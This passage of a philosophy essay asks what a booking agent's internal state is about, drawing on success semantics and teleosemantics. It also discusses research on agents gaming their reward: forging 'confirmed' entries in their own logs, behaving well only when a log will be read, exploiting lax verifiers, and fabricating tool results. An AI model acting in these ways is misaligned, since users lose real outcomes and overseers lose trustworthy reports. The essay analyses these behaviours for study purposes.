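R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action available there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose opening the restaurant's web page brings no reward, but booking from that page has an estimated value of 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the page is 0.5, the formula gives 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the estimate for opening the page goes up even though that step brought no reward.

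Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to reward over a whole episode. Recording the total reward that followed each action can be enough, without Q-learning, as long as later results influence earlier choices. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons.

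Butlin's proposal, like Shea's account of success, depends on a system's history. A system remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A system that learned to copy it, example by example, would not be an agent even if it behaved identically. Butlin also holds that language models that have learned only to predict text are not agents. So a system that learned from scored attempts at whole bookings could have goals, while one that had only imitated recordings of successful bookings would not.

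Others put more weight on behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that how language models act in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but that the evidence isn't decisive. They were assessing much weaker models than those that now make bookings.

Premise 2 requires more than an agent with goals. On Butlin's account, the agent's goal is greater reward. If the agent gets its reward when the confirmation arrives, nothing in the account makes the dinner part of that goal.

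### The model, the scaffold or the whole loop

In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of an agent has the content. It could be the language model, the current state of the whole scaffold (the model with its memory and other software), or a loop of tool use over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

*AI Wellbeing* locates beliefs in the memory. It discusses simulated characters, built by Park and colleagues (2023), that each keep a running file of observations and plans in English. One character, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited its neighbours and asked what they would like to do there. The paper's best candidates for a character's beliefs are sentences in its file. On that view, many of the character's beliefs would remain if a developer replaced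 the language model.

On the historical version, it is natural to look for B's content in the model, because that is what training changes. A sentence in a file, such as "open on Fridays", already means something in English, so we would have to see how the agent uses it to find out whether it also has content for the agent.

A model never books a table by itself, but B can be in the model and still get its content from the success of the model, the harness and the booking tool together. Similarly, a frog's eye doesn't eat flies, but its states are about flies because of what they contribute to a frog that eats them. It would therefore be a mistake to look for B's content in the model's text output alone.

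### Cojocariu's objection: borrowed selection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a form of selection but denies that it is the form teleosemantics needs. Philosophers developed the theory for creatures such as frogs and bees. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so its states are tested against the world they are about. Language models learn from text. Human raters supply the standard of correctness, and training rewards models for producing suitable language, not for coping with an environment. In Cojocariu's view, a model only borrows people's connection to the world.

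Cojocariu also distinguishes being caused by the world from responding to it. The frog's detector responds to the world, since it stops firing when a fly leaves. But a language model that settlers took to Mars might still recommend stepping outside for fresh air, because its training text came from Earth. Cojocariu thinks this would begin to change only when the settlers' own texts entered its training.

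The best reply on behalf of agents starts from Cojocariu's condition that selection must take place in a medium in contact with what the states are about. A rater's opinion of some text may not meet this condition, but a score that depends instead on whether four people got dinner does. An agent that reads live web pages also responds to changes without being retrained. If the owners decide to close on Fridays and update their page, B stops occurring. This connection depends on a person editing a page, and it failed on the Friday of the wedding, but a frog's detector can fail too. Even the model on Mars might give better advice if the settlers mentioned where they were, though Cojocariu could say that it was still responding only to text.

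Cojocariu also holds that an organism learns about the world through one encounter after another, from its own place in it, and that training on large batches of data in parallel is no substitute. Developers could easily train an agent on thousands of bookings at once, and that agent would not meet this requirement. But the requirement seems too strong for teleosemantics, since natural selection worked on many frogs at once.

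The hardest part of the objection to answer concerns needs. An agent doesn't need the dinners it books, and a locked door doesn't harm it. Cojocariu thinks that selection gives states content only when it serves the organism's own needs. Shea holds that learning from feedback can also give states content, and Cojocariu grants that this makes extending the account to language models plausible at first sight. But a pigeon that learns to press a bar for food needs the food, whatever the experimenter intended. An agent's reward is whatever its developers choose to score, and it is much easier for them to score a confirmation message than to check that the dinner took place.

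## Whether the agent aims at the outcome or at the confirmation message

Success semantics can give B a truth condition only if something else settles whether the agent wants a table or a confirmation. Since the theory uses desires to explain what beliefs are about, a defender needs an account of at least a few desires that doesn't mention beliefs.

### What makes a desire go away

Whyte offered such an account in a 1991 paper, *The Normal Rewards of Success*. It improves on Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Russell's idea covers too much, since a glass of sour milk can also put an end to a desire for food. Whyte added that the right result must reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Someone who finds food in the fridge is more likely to go there the next time they are hungry, but nobody goes back for more sour milk. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire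 fulfilment conditions*, puts the account formally, in what amounts to four steps:

1. The desire causes an action.
2. The action brings about a result.
3. The result makes the desire go away.
4. The desire's going away makes it more likely to cause the same action in future.

The desire is then for that result. Whyte meant this account to cover only "basic" desires. It can't cover a desire to be cremated, for example, because the person who had it is no longer alive to learn from the result.

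In training, an agent calls the tool to make a booking, reads "confirmed" and stops trying to book, and the score makes similar calls more likely. An agent that runs out of time also stops trying, but it scores zero, so training doesn't reinforce running out of time. The definition seems to imply that the agent wants the confirmation.

However, the definition was written for animals, in which a single brain both ends the desire and does the learning. In an AI agent, separate systems can do these two things. Suppose developers score each booking by whether the restaurant later records the party as seated. If the agent books on Tuesday for a dinner on Friday, the confirmation ends its attempt, but the dinner determines the score. No single result then both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour, as Whyte requires. We could drop the first condition and say that the agent wants whatever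 reinforces its behaviour. The agent would then want the dinner (or perhaps the record of it), and the theory would be close to Papineau's, on which a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it.

Whyte's account also concerns what would reinforce the behaviour, whether or not anything ever has. Shojaeenejad (2017), in the thesis *Success Semantics*, contrasts this with Dretske's view, which relies on what actually reinforced the behaviour. Whyte's account can therefore attribute desires to Swampman, who has no past. It is less clear what the account implies for a model whose weights no longer change, since nothing reinforces such a model's behaviour unless developers train it again. In that case, what would reinforce the behaviour depends on the score they use.

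### Real and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that the definition is wrong even about the desire for cherries. Suppose a woman wants cherries, and a friend slips some into her handbag without her noticing. She has what she wanted, but she keeps looking for cherries, and the gift reinforces nothing she did. An agent likewise keeps trying to book a table if the booking service reserves one but the network fails before the reply arrives.

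A desire can also go away without being satisfied. Suppose the woman wants real cherries, which she thinks are healthier, and eats imitation ones that taste the same. Her desire goes away and she becomes more likely to return to the same stall, although she hasn't had what she wanted. The Friday of the wedding is similar, because the agent stops looking and learns to book the same way again. In Shojaeenejad's own example, which is even closer to the wedding case, someone sends money to a fraudulent investment service, sees the balance on the screen go up, and is encouraged to send more.

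These cases show that a definition based on what satisfies someone can misidentify what they want, but they don't show that the agent wanted a table all along. We know the woman wants real cherries because she would reject the imitations if she found out. We would need similar evidence about the agent before calling the confirmation an imitation of what it wanted.

### Would better senses settle it?

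Whyte repaired this by saying that a basic desire is for whatever would, under normal conditions, satisfy it and reinforce the behaviour. To explain "normal", Whyte proposed that the result must go on satisfying the desire however much the agent's perception improves. A woman who could taste the difference, for example, would no longer be satisfied with imitation cherries. "Normal" can't mean "conditions in which only the right thing satisfies the desire", because that would be circular, or "usual", because people can be wrong most of the time.

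One way to test this is to give the agent a live camera feed from the restaurant's doorway and see what it does when the booking is "confirmed" but the camera shows a locked door and a notice about a wedding. If it starts looking for another table, it was aiming to get a table, but if it reports that the job is done, it seems to have been aiming for the confirmation.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't decide what counts as an improvement in perception without assuming what the person wants, which makes the account circular. This could happen with the camera, since each test can detect only the kind of mistake it was designed to detect. We chose the camera because we were thinking about tables. Someone who thought the agent wanted confirmations would give it better ways to recognise forged messages, and would find that forged messages no longer satisfied it.

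Shojaeenejad thinks the circularity is less obvious than Hattiangadi suggests, because we could define improvement without mentioning desires, as becoming able to tell more states of the world apart. But this definition counts too many changes as improvements. What the woman would want if she could distinguish microscopic events has nothing to do with what she wants now, and we seem to need to know what she wants already in order to pick out the relevant distinction, between real and imitation cherries.

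Better perception might also change the desire instead of revealing it, as when someone with a finer palate comes to want only a particular kind of cherry. The risk is greater for an AI agent, since teaching it to use a camera could mean retraining it. Nor does better perception help when people get what they want without doing anything. Shojaeenejad imagines an outside force that makes a paralysed person chew and swallow cherries, which leaves no behaviour to reinforce. Similarly, the user's sister might have booked the table before the agent began.

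### Starting from inner states

Shojaeenejad's solution is to keep Whyte's original definition, without normal conditions, and apply it to simpler desires. A desire for cherries isn't basic, because whether it goes away depends on whether the person believes they have had cherries. A desire for a cherry-like taste doesn't depend on any such belief. Imitation cherries provide the taste as well as real ones, so whatever ends the desire also fulfils it. Even an infant with no beliefs about its own desires could have this one. Shojaeenejad calls these immediate desires. They can also go away when there is no behaviour to reinforce, as in the forced feeding, so the definition requires only a tendency to reinforce whatever behaviour led to the result.

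Immediate desires have to be for states of the agent itself, because whatever ends the desire must directly detect the thing desired, without relying on outside signs that could be misleading. But these states needn't be conscious, so an AI system could have them. Shojaeenejad's example is an elaborate thermostat that orders fuel at different tank levels, depending on which of its goal-like and belief-like states are active.

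The obvious candidate for what the booking agent desires is the state it enters when it reads "confirmed". On the Friday of the wedding it does enter this state, so the desire is fulfilled and there is no mistake. But the agent could enter the same state without booking anything, for example if it can write "confirmed" into the log it reads back.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives conditions under which this kind of shortcut increases the reward an agent observes. The conditions are that observed reward is at most 1, that honest work brings an average of at most *r*, which is less than 1, and that some action on the reward channel always brings 1. An agent that maximises observed reward then gains, on average, at least 1 − *r* more from the shortcut than from honest work. If the best honest booking agent gets confirmations for 90 per cent of its attempts,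 forging them would raise the average reward by 0.1 per attempt.

An agent can aim at the confirmation message without forging one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses rewards for intermediate steps, which developers use to speed up learning. In the paper's main example, the agent keeps returning to the intermediate step instead of going on to the goal. A booking agent might similarly make a second and a third reservation for the same evening.

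In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built something like immediate desires into simple game-playing agents. Each agent had three numbers representing needs to see new views, pick something up and open a door. The numbers started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total drive was the sum of their squares, and it received a reward equal to any fall in that drive. It also received a reward for completing its task, which was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer gave them a button that reset their needs to zero, they learned the task in only 2 of 80.

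The agents' choices stayed close to random, so although this looks like a preference for relief over work, they hadn't learned to pursue relief very well either. Metoyer also calculated that the best strategy was to press the button once or twice and still finish the task. The experiment shows that easy relief can stop an agent from learning what the designer intended, but it is weak evidence that the agents wanted relief. In a further test, a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for the agents to learn the task in every run.

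### From inner states to tables

People want many things besides states of themselves, so a theory that starts from immediate desires has to explain these other desires too. Shojaeenejad explains them in stages. A desire for a cherry-like taste gives content to simple beliefs, such as the belief that the juice in the fridge tastes of cherries. These beliefs give content to further desires. A state is a desire to have that juice in the fridge if, together with the simple beliefs, it causes actions that make the juice more likely to be there if the beliefs are true. That desire in turn gives content to a belief about which shop sells the juice, and so on. People can be wrong about whether they have fulfilled the later desires, since the bottle they bought may contain something else.

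The theory supports the software reading of the agent, at least initially. If the agent's immediate desire is for the state it enters on reading "confirmed", then B is true if booking Friday will lead to that state, which depends on whether the software accepts Friday. The restaurant matters only if the agent also desires a table.

The definition of such a desire is too easy to meet. A booking that the software accepts raises the chance of getting a table, but it also raises the chance of an entry appearing on the restaurant's screen and of another couple having to eat elsewhere. Chandler makes this point about Whyte's own rule for desires that aren't basic, under which a desire is for whatever its actions are guaranteed to bring about if the agent's beliefs are true. Actions bring about much more than people care about. To single out the table, the agent would have to behave differently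 when the table and the other effects don't occur together, for example by phoning the restaurant after it has the confirmation.

Chandler's main objection is that Whyte's way of building up from basic desires can't get started. Suppose we know what one basic desire is for, and want to use it to find the content of the beliefs that work with it. There are two possibilities:

- These beliefs work with no other desire. Then their content can't help us find the content of any other desire.
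- These beliefs also work with other desires. Then we can't find their content yet, because Whyte's principle says that a true belief guarantees the fulfilment of *any* desire it works with, and we don't know what the other desires are for.

B is in the second position. The agent uses it to book dinners, send couriers and arrange for guests to collect their coats, so we can't say what B is about without knowing what the agent aims at in all three tasks.

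Shojaeenejad's stages avoid the deadlock because immediate desires alone fix the content of the simplest beliefs. But they lose an advantage of Whyte's principle, under which the courier and the coat counted against the software reading because neither task uses the booking software. If the desire for confirmations has already fixed B's content, those tasks can't change it. They could still count against the software reading if they ended in immediate desires of their own, since a courier's "delivered" message doesn't depend on whether the booking software accepts Friday.

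### One hundred bookings

Suppose an agent in training makes 100 confirmed bookings, and the restaurants keep a table for 95 of them. In those 95 cases, an internal state that tracks tables would lead to the same result as one that tracks confirmations. Training can therefore favour one state over the other only through the remaining 5 cases, and only if the score depends on whether the table was there.

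To put numbers on this, let each success score 1. An agent that tracks confirmations books as soon as the software will accept. An agent that tracks tables phones the restaurant first, and if there will be no table it books one somewhere else. The call takes time, so developers deduct 0.01 for it. These are the average scores per booking:

| What the score registers | Agent that tracks confirmations | Agent that tracks tables |
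|---|---|---|
| Confirmations only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Confirmations, with a random 10% of bookings checked for a table | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Tables | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If developers score only confirmations, training favours the agent that ignores tables, because phoning lowers the score and earns nothing. If phoning carried no penalty, both agents would score the same, and training would not push the model out of whichever state it was already in. Checking 10 per cent of bookings isn't enough. It catches an average of half a missing table per 100 bookings, which lowers the score of the agent that ignores tables by 0.005 per booking, half the penalty for a phone call. Developers would have to check more than 20 per cent of bookings or increase the penalty for each missing table they found. If the penalty were ten times as large, checking 10 per cent would have the same average effect as checking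 every booking at the original penalty.

The confirmation is quite a good score by the usual measures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of failures that the score wrongly rewards, and the false negative rate as the share of successes it wrongly rejects. Suppose the software also refused 20 bookings, none of which would have produced a table. The score then rewarded 5 of the 25 failures, so the false positive rate is 0.2. If it rejected no successes, the false negative rate is 0, and the learning signal has 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8 of its full strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that as long as this number is above zero, errors in the score tend to slow learning without changing where it ends up, though false positives often do more damage than false negatives.

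That is reassuring only if missing tables are spread evenly among the failures. They probably aren't, since restaurants that neglect their software may accept every booking, and an agent that aims at confirmations could learn to choose those restaurants. Suppose that at first the agent gets 80 confirmations from 100 attempts, and 5 per cent of them have no table, so it secures 76 tables. After more training its score rises to 90 confirmations, but 20 per cent of them have no table, so it secures only 72.

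Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe the conditions under which this happens. They also prove that no one can detect it from the training record of every request, response and score, which would look the same whether all the confirmed bookings had tables or some did not. Checking whether some of the accepted results were correct can supply the missing information. In their experiments, training that used such checks produced fewer wrongly accepted results and more correct ones.

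On the historical version of success semantics, tables can't explain why B persisted if the score came only from confirmations, because the scores would have been the same if the restaurants had kept none of the 95 tables. The tables might still matter indirectly if the developers chose to score confirmations because a confirmation usually means a table, and would have changed the scoring if that weren't true.

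### Goals from users and goals from training

Most agents get their specific task from a user, not from training. The request determines what counts as success for the user, but it doesn't show that the agent has the same goal.

An instructed goal can't be basic in Whyte's sense, because it may last for only one conversation and fulfilling it need not reinforce anything. Training reinforced a general disposition to do what users ask, or at least to do what scored well when they asked. But a goal that comes from another goal can still have its own content. A courier who works for the money also wants to get this parcel to this address, and will turn back if they notice they left it at the wrong house. Similarly, an agent that training has shaped to get high scores could want a table while it works on a task.

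We can look for evidence that an agent aims at the outcome, rather than the confirmation message, by changing the instruction. Suppose one user wants dinner, and another wants only proof of a booking for a visa application. After seeing "confirmed", the agent phones the restaurant to check the diner's booking but not the traveller's. The simplest explanation is that it has different goals in the two tasks. If it stops at "confirmed" in both cases, we have no reason to think it aims to get anyone a table.

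Phoning the restaurant wouldn't prove that the agent wanted a table, since the people who rated its work in training may have liked to see it make the call. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that different motives can produce very similar behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. One motive it lists is "apparent-success seeking". An agent with this motive might phone the restaurant only when someone will read its log.

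Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* treats goals written into a character's description as possible desires. Patrick Butlin raises a more basic doubt in his abstract for *The agency in language agents*, listed on PhilPeople: it isn't obvious that such systems are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. If they aren't agents, an instruction may only give the model a text to continue, and the only goals success semantics could use would be the user's.

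An agent trained with rewards might want what its training rewarded, or what it has come to expect a reward for. According to Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory of desire, to want something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. On this theory, an agent scored on confirmations would want the confirmation. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) argues that to want something is, roughly, for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. On this view, the agent could more plausibly want the table itself, because it could come to expect a reward whenever it learns that a restaurant will keep a table free.

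The agent might still expect reward only for the confirmation message, since confirmations usually come from restaurants that are open. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that the restaurant will be closed on Friday but that its software will accept the booking anyway, and then measuring how much reward the agent expects. If the expected reward stays as high as before, the agent was predicting only a confirmation. If it falls even though the agent knows the message will come, the agent has come to expect reward partly for the table itself.

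## How independent checks can tie a state to the distant fact

The tests so far depend on what an agent does with B. We can also look at what causes B, which seems to avoid having to know first what the agent wants. The agent enters B after reading a web page, so a third possible reading is that B is about the words that reached the model (the text reading). On the Friday of the wedding, B was true on this reading, because the page listed the restaurant as open.

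### The toad and the worm

The standard example of the distal content problem is a toad's prey detector. T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active when a worm crawls past, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. Light from the worm makes a worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina, and the optic nerve carries a signal from there to the midbrain. The problem is to explain why activity in these cells means that there is a worm, and not that there is a worm-shaped pattern on the retina. Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the detector has the function of responding to both, since it can respond to worms only by responding to patterns on the retina.

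Garson separates the distal content problem from the question of which property of the worm the toad represents. Some philosophers think the toad's cells mean "food" and others "worm", while Karen Neander thinks they mean that something small and elongated is moving in the direction of its length. All of them take the cells to be about the thing on the ground in front of the toad, and the distal content problem is to explain why that is right.

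We can't tie a state to the distant fact by choosing whatever the state matches most often. Each link in the chain adds errors, so we would generally end up with the nearest link. Suppose states like B match the web page 99 per cent of the time, and web pages match the restaurants 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the states match the restaurants about 94 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05).

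Usefulness seems a better guide, because a pattern on the retina doesn't feed a toad and a web page doesn't feed four people, but it doesn't single out the prey over the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that food is no use to a frog that can't detect it. A frog detects its prey only if light from the prey forms an image in its eye, so its past meals required the image as much as the fly.

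A defender of success semantics can reply that the page only helped to produce B. Once the agent is in B, whether its booking leads to a dinner depends on the restaurant, not the page. That is a good reply if the agent is trying to get people a dinner, but that is part of what is in dispute.

### Neander: near links as means

Neander's solution is that a system responds to near links as a means of responding to far ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a perceptual state R is about a distant thing C, and not about a nearer cause P, under two conditions:

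1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, that was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The toad responds to patterns on its retina in order to respond to worms, not the other way around. Neander also describes this asymmetry in terms of information, saying that the pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa.

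On this account, an agent can have states about a distant fact even if it has only one route to that fact. An agent that had only read web pages could still have states about restaurants if training favoured responding to the words "open on Friday" because this helped it respond to what restaurants do. If its score came only from booking confirmations, training favoured responding to those words because this helped it get bookings accepted.

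Time poses a difficulty, however. For Neander, a system responds to something only if that thing causes the response, and the restaurant's being open on Friday can't cause anything on the Tuesday before. The owners' plan to open causes the words on the page. Neander offers the theory only for perception, and it would need to be extended to cover beliefs about the future. As it stands, the theory ties B only to the owners' plan. The plan is already well beyond the text, and B would still have been false on the Friday of the wedding, since the owners had decided to close.

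Price and Artiga doubt that the second condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea, and Peter Schulte argues that it can tie a state to something too distant, namely properties hidden beneath an object's surface.

### Dretske: several routes to one state

Dretske thought that the problem has no clear answer for a creature with only one way of detecting something. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into oxygen-free sediment, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske saw no principled way to decide whether the bacteria's magnets then misrepresented the location of the oxygen-free sediment or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

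A second way of detecting a distant thing helps tie a state to it. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either puts it in the same internal state. Because either one produces the state, the state can't be about the sight or the sound in particular, and the two have the snake in common.

The booking agent could also reach B in several ways. It might read the restaurant's website or the transcript of a phone call in which a waiter says that they open on Fridays, or it might look at a customer's photograph of the sign on the door. Suppose it enters states like B on 100 occasions, 50 because of a website, 30 because of a transcript and 20 because of a photograph, and 95 of the resulting bookings lead to dinners. The restaurant was open all 95 times. No single kind of message produced the state more than 50 times, so none of them is a natural candidate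 for the state's content.

For this to work, all three sources must produce the same state, and the agent must use it in the same way whichever source produced it. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes Dretske's remark that our beliefs "do not themselves testify to their causal origin". B may be different, because a model could have one state for "the website says so" and another for "a waiter says so", and each could be about its own kind of message.

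If researchers found a pattern of activity that appears after all three sources, that wouldn't show what the pattern is about, since it would match the messages as well as the restaurant. One speaker in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complains that most research on the inner workings of AI models doesn't address this sort of difficulty.

Dretske's idea suits B better than Neander's in one respect, because it doesn't require a fact to cause the state that indicates it. On Dretske's definition, a state indicates a fact if, under suitable background conditions, the fact always holds when the state occurs. This can happen because the two share a cause. B can therefore indicate that the restaurant will be open on Friday, since the owners' plan leads both to the words on the page and to the restaurant opening. But the plan may also lead the booking software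 to accept Friday, so B can indicate that too, which is a problem for the restaurant reading.

### Learning to use a new source

Someone who thinks B is about messages can still propose that B means that either a website lists the restaurant as open, a waiter says it is open, or a photograph shows it open. At least one of these was true on each of the 95 occasions.

Dretske answered that some creatures can learn new cues that produce the same internal state. If the kangaroo rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the old list of sights and sounds that produce the state is no longer complete. The rat can keep learning new cues, so no fixed list of them describes what the state is about throughout the rat's life.

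Suppose the agent finds a local bakery's published delivery rounds and learns that the bakery takes bread to the restaurant only on days when the restaurant opens. The agent begins to enter B when it reads "Friday: 12 loaves". If B meant the old list, then either its meaning changed when the agent found the bakery's page, or the agent made a mistake when it first relied on that page, even though the booking led to a good dinner. Both conclusions are odd, and we can avoid them if B is about the restaurant.

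Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, and that its list of signs is then complete. Garson's version of the argument seems to avoid this objection. Garson holds that the state's content is never a list of signs, even for one animal at one moment, because the mechanism's function is to produce the state in response to whatever signs the animal learns to use. That function isn't tied to any particular signs, and it stays the same whether or not the animal lives to learn another.

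A more serious worry is that the requirement excludes too much. Under it, senses that work from birth without learning seem to lack definite content, and Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition. It would also exclude a model that can't learn a new source because its weights are fixed and it keeps no notes. An agent that can learn from its notes, or within a single task, might meet the requirement without changing its weights.

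What the agent's states are about also depends on why it keeps a new source. If it keeps the bakery's page because the page predicts confirmations, and not because bookings based on it led to dinners, its states could still be about nothing beyond the booking software, however many sources it learns to use. So several routes can rule out any one message as the content of B, but feedback is also needed to determine whether B is about the restaurant or the software.

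### Schulte's alternative and Garson's reply

Schulte's 2018 solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception steady while the signals reaching the senses change, as when white paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. A toad's detector can respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the toad's view or, when the object is much closer, 32 degrees. Since no single pattern on the retina normally causes the response, Schulte concludes that the response is about the object.

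Schulte also has to rule out that a state is about a long list of retinal patterns. He does this with a naturalness condition, which holds that a state is about its most natural normal cause, the one least like a list. (A further immediacy condition is meant to keep content from reaching too far along the causal chain.) For B, "the restaurant is open on Friday" is one condition, while "a website lists it as open, or a waiter says so, or a photograph shows it" is three joined by "or". The naturalness condition therefore favours the restaurant, even if the agent never learns another source.

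Garson prefers Dretske's solution partly because a constancy mechanism is only a special case of what Dretske described, a mechanism that turns many different inputs into one state. As far as Garson can tell, constancy mechanisms work within a single sense such as vision, whereas the kind Dretske described can combine sight, sound and smell. Schulte's argument for requiring a constancy mechanism supports the more general requirement just as well. Garson compares Schulte's argument to arguing that knowledge must be justified true belief because nobody can know what is false or what they don't believe. Those reasons support only the requirement of true belief.

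Garson's other reason is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. Schulte adds it because the theory would otherwise give the wrong answer. Dretske adds no new principle and only points out that some animals can learn new signs, so the problem of the list doesn't arise for them.

Schulte could say that the theory covers only perception, and so doesn't need to explain states that combine several senses. Garson anticipates this and replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) answers that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two problems of its own, one empirical and one about functions that change. The second problem could also affect the agent. If learning about the bakery gives the agent's detector a new function, B's content might change too, though the argument was meant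 to show that the content stays the same.

We need Dretske's more general condition for the booking agent, because a website, a phone call and a photograph don't all come through one sense. I don't think Garson's complaint about naturalness is decisive.

Content is supposed to help explain why behaviour succeeds. In Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, it connects behaviour with distant features that the agent reacts to and then acts on. A list of the different sources behind the agent's bookings explains what triggers them, but only the restaurant's being open explains why they all lead to dinners. This is a reason to prefer that single condition to the list, and it doesn't depend on our wanting that answer.

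The ability to use several sources isn't enough if the agent never used it in training. Balthazar makes this point about Schulte's theory in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. If ancestral toads had always met the same retinal pattern, that pattern would be as good a candidate for what their state represents as the worm, even if their eyes could have coped with other patterns. Likewise, on a historical theory, if an agent could read photographs but saw only websites in training, the words on websites would remain a candidate.

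### When every route ends in text

The text reading doesn't have to rely on a list. The phone transcript is text, and another program may describe the photograph in words before the model receives it. All three routes then share one simple feature, some text saying that the restaurant is open.

Balthazar raises a similar objection to Schulte, using colour. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light falling on it and a grey surface next to it reflects half. In light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the light drops to 3, the eye receives 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could see the first surface as white both times by treating the brightest area as white. The amounts of light have changed, but the same area is still the brightest, which is a fact about the light reaching the eye. So a single near cause, rather than a list of alternatives,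 is present every time.

The same system makes mistakes in uneven light. If 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 from the white and 4.5 from the grey, so the system sees the grey surface as white. The agent was in much the same position on the Friday of the wedding, when it followed misleading text.

But the text reading doesn't fit the bakery's page, because "Friday: 12 loaves" doesn't say that the restaurant is open. We could change the reading to "some text shows that the restaurant is open", but then we can't say which texts count without mentioning the restaurant. We could try "some text of the kind that puts the agent in B", but then B could hardly ever be false. Many models also take in images directly, so the reading would have to cover "some text or image". The messages may still have some simpler feature in common, but it is hard to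 think of one that the bakery's page would share.

If the sources aren't independent, a different near candidate remains possible. Suppose the website, the waiter and the sign on the door all repeat the regular opening hours that the owners set years ago. B could then be about the regular hours, which didn't change for the wedding. Checking by several routes rules out a link as what B is about only if at least one route bypasses that link. A call to one of the owners, who knows about the wedding, would bypass the regular hours.

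An agent can also learn more in training when its sources are independent. If two sources are each wrong about one Friday in 20, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5 per cent of Fridays (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). On those days, an agent that works out which source is right can get a higher score based on dinners. If both sources copy the same calendar, they never disagree, and the agent learns nothing about the first from using the second.

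### Behaviour that would separate the readings

If we know that a user wants dinner and that the agent is trying to provide it, the restaurant reading and the text reading predict different behaviour in some cases.

| Situation | If B is about whether some text says "open" | If B is about whether the restaurant is open |
|---|---|---|
| The website has been wrong on three recent Fridays | The agent still enters B when it reads the website | The agent stops relying on the website |
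| The page is a year old | The agent has no reason to look further | The agent looks for a second source |
| After the confirmation, a waiter writes that the restaurant will be closed | B remains, because the website still says "open" | The agent gives up B and books elsewhere |
| The agent can edit the restaurant's website | Typing "open on Friday" would make B true | Typing it would make no difference to B |

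If an agent distrusts a website because of its record, that is evidence against the text reading, since the record doesn't affect what the website says now. Looking for a second source is also evidence against it, because on the text reading there is nothing left to check once some text says "open". If the agent acts against a confirmation, treating the plan as a failure even though the software has accepted the booking, that counts against the software reading too.

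None of these tests is decisive on its own. Training may have taught the agent a fixed routine of phoning whenever a page is old. It would be more convincing if the agent compared sources in situations that its training didn't cover, and if what it learned about one source changed how it used the others. For example, if the agent found out that the waiter reads the hours from the website, it should stop treating the waiter as a second source, which an agent that only counted texts would have no reason to do.

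A defender of the text reading could accept all this behaviour and still say that B is about what texts will contain in the long run, including any later complaints about a locked door. That is hard to refute by experiment, because whatever the agent learns about the restaurant reaches it through some message. But people learn about restaurants only through their senses, and tests of their behaviour could not easily rule out the claim that their beliefs are about what they will see and hear in the long run. If this difficulty doesn't stop people's beliefs from being about restaurants, it is not enough by itself to stop B from being about one.

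## What agents do when the message and the outcome disagree

On the Friday of the wedding, the agent received a confirmation, but the restaurant was closed. Researchers now create many such cases on purpose, usually to test how reliable agents are. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence of what B is about, because a careful human assistant who saw the same web page and confirmation would also have told the user that the table was booked. The useful cases are those in which the agent found out, or could have found out, that the message was wrong.

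### Results that look correct

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, look up values such as an account balance with a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not answering. With their standard prompt, Gemini gave no dishonest answers when the tool's reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the reply had "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3 per cent of its answers were dishonest. The value was missing in both cases, so the difference came from how the reply presented the failure.

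The model could usually recognise unusable replies when it had to classify them. Across all eight kinds of failure, 14.1 per cent of its answers were dishonest, but this fell to 0.87 per cent when one added sentence made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering.

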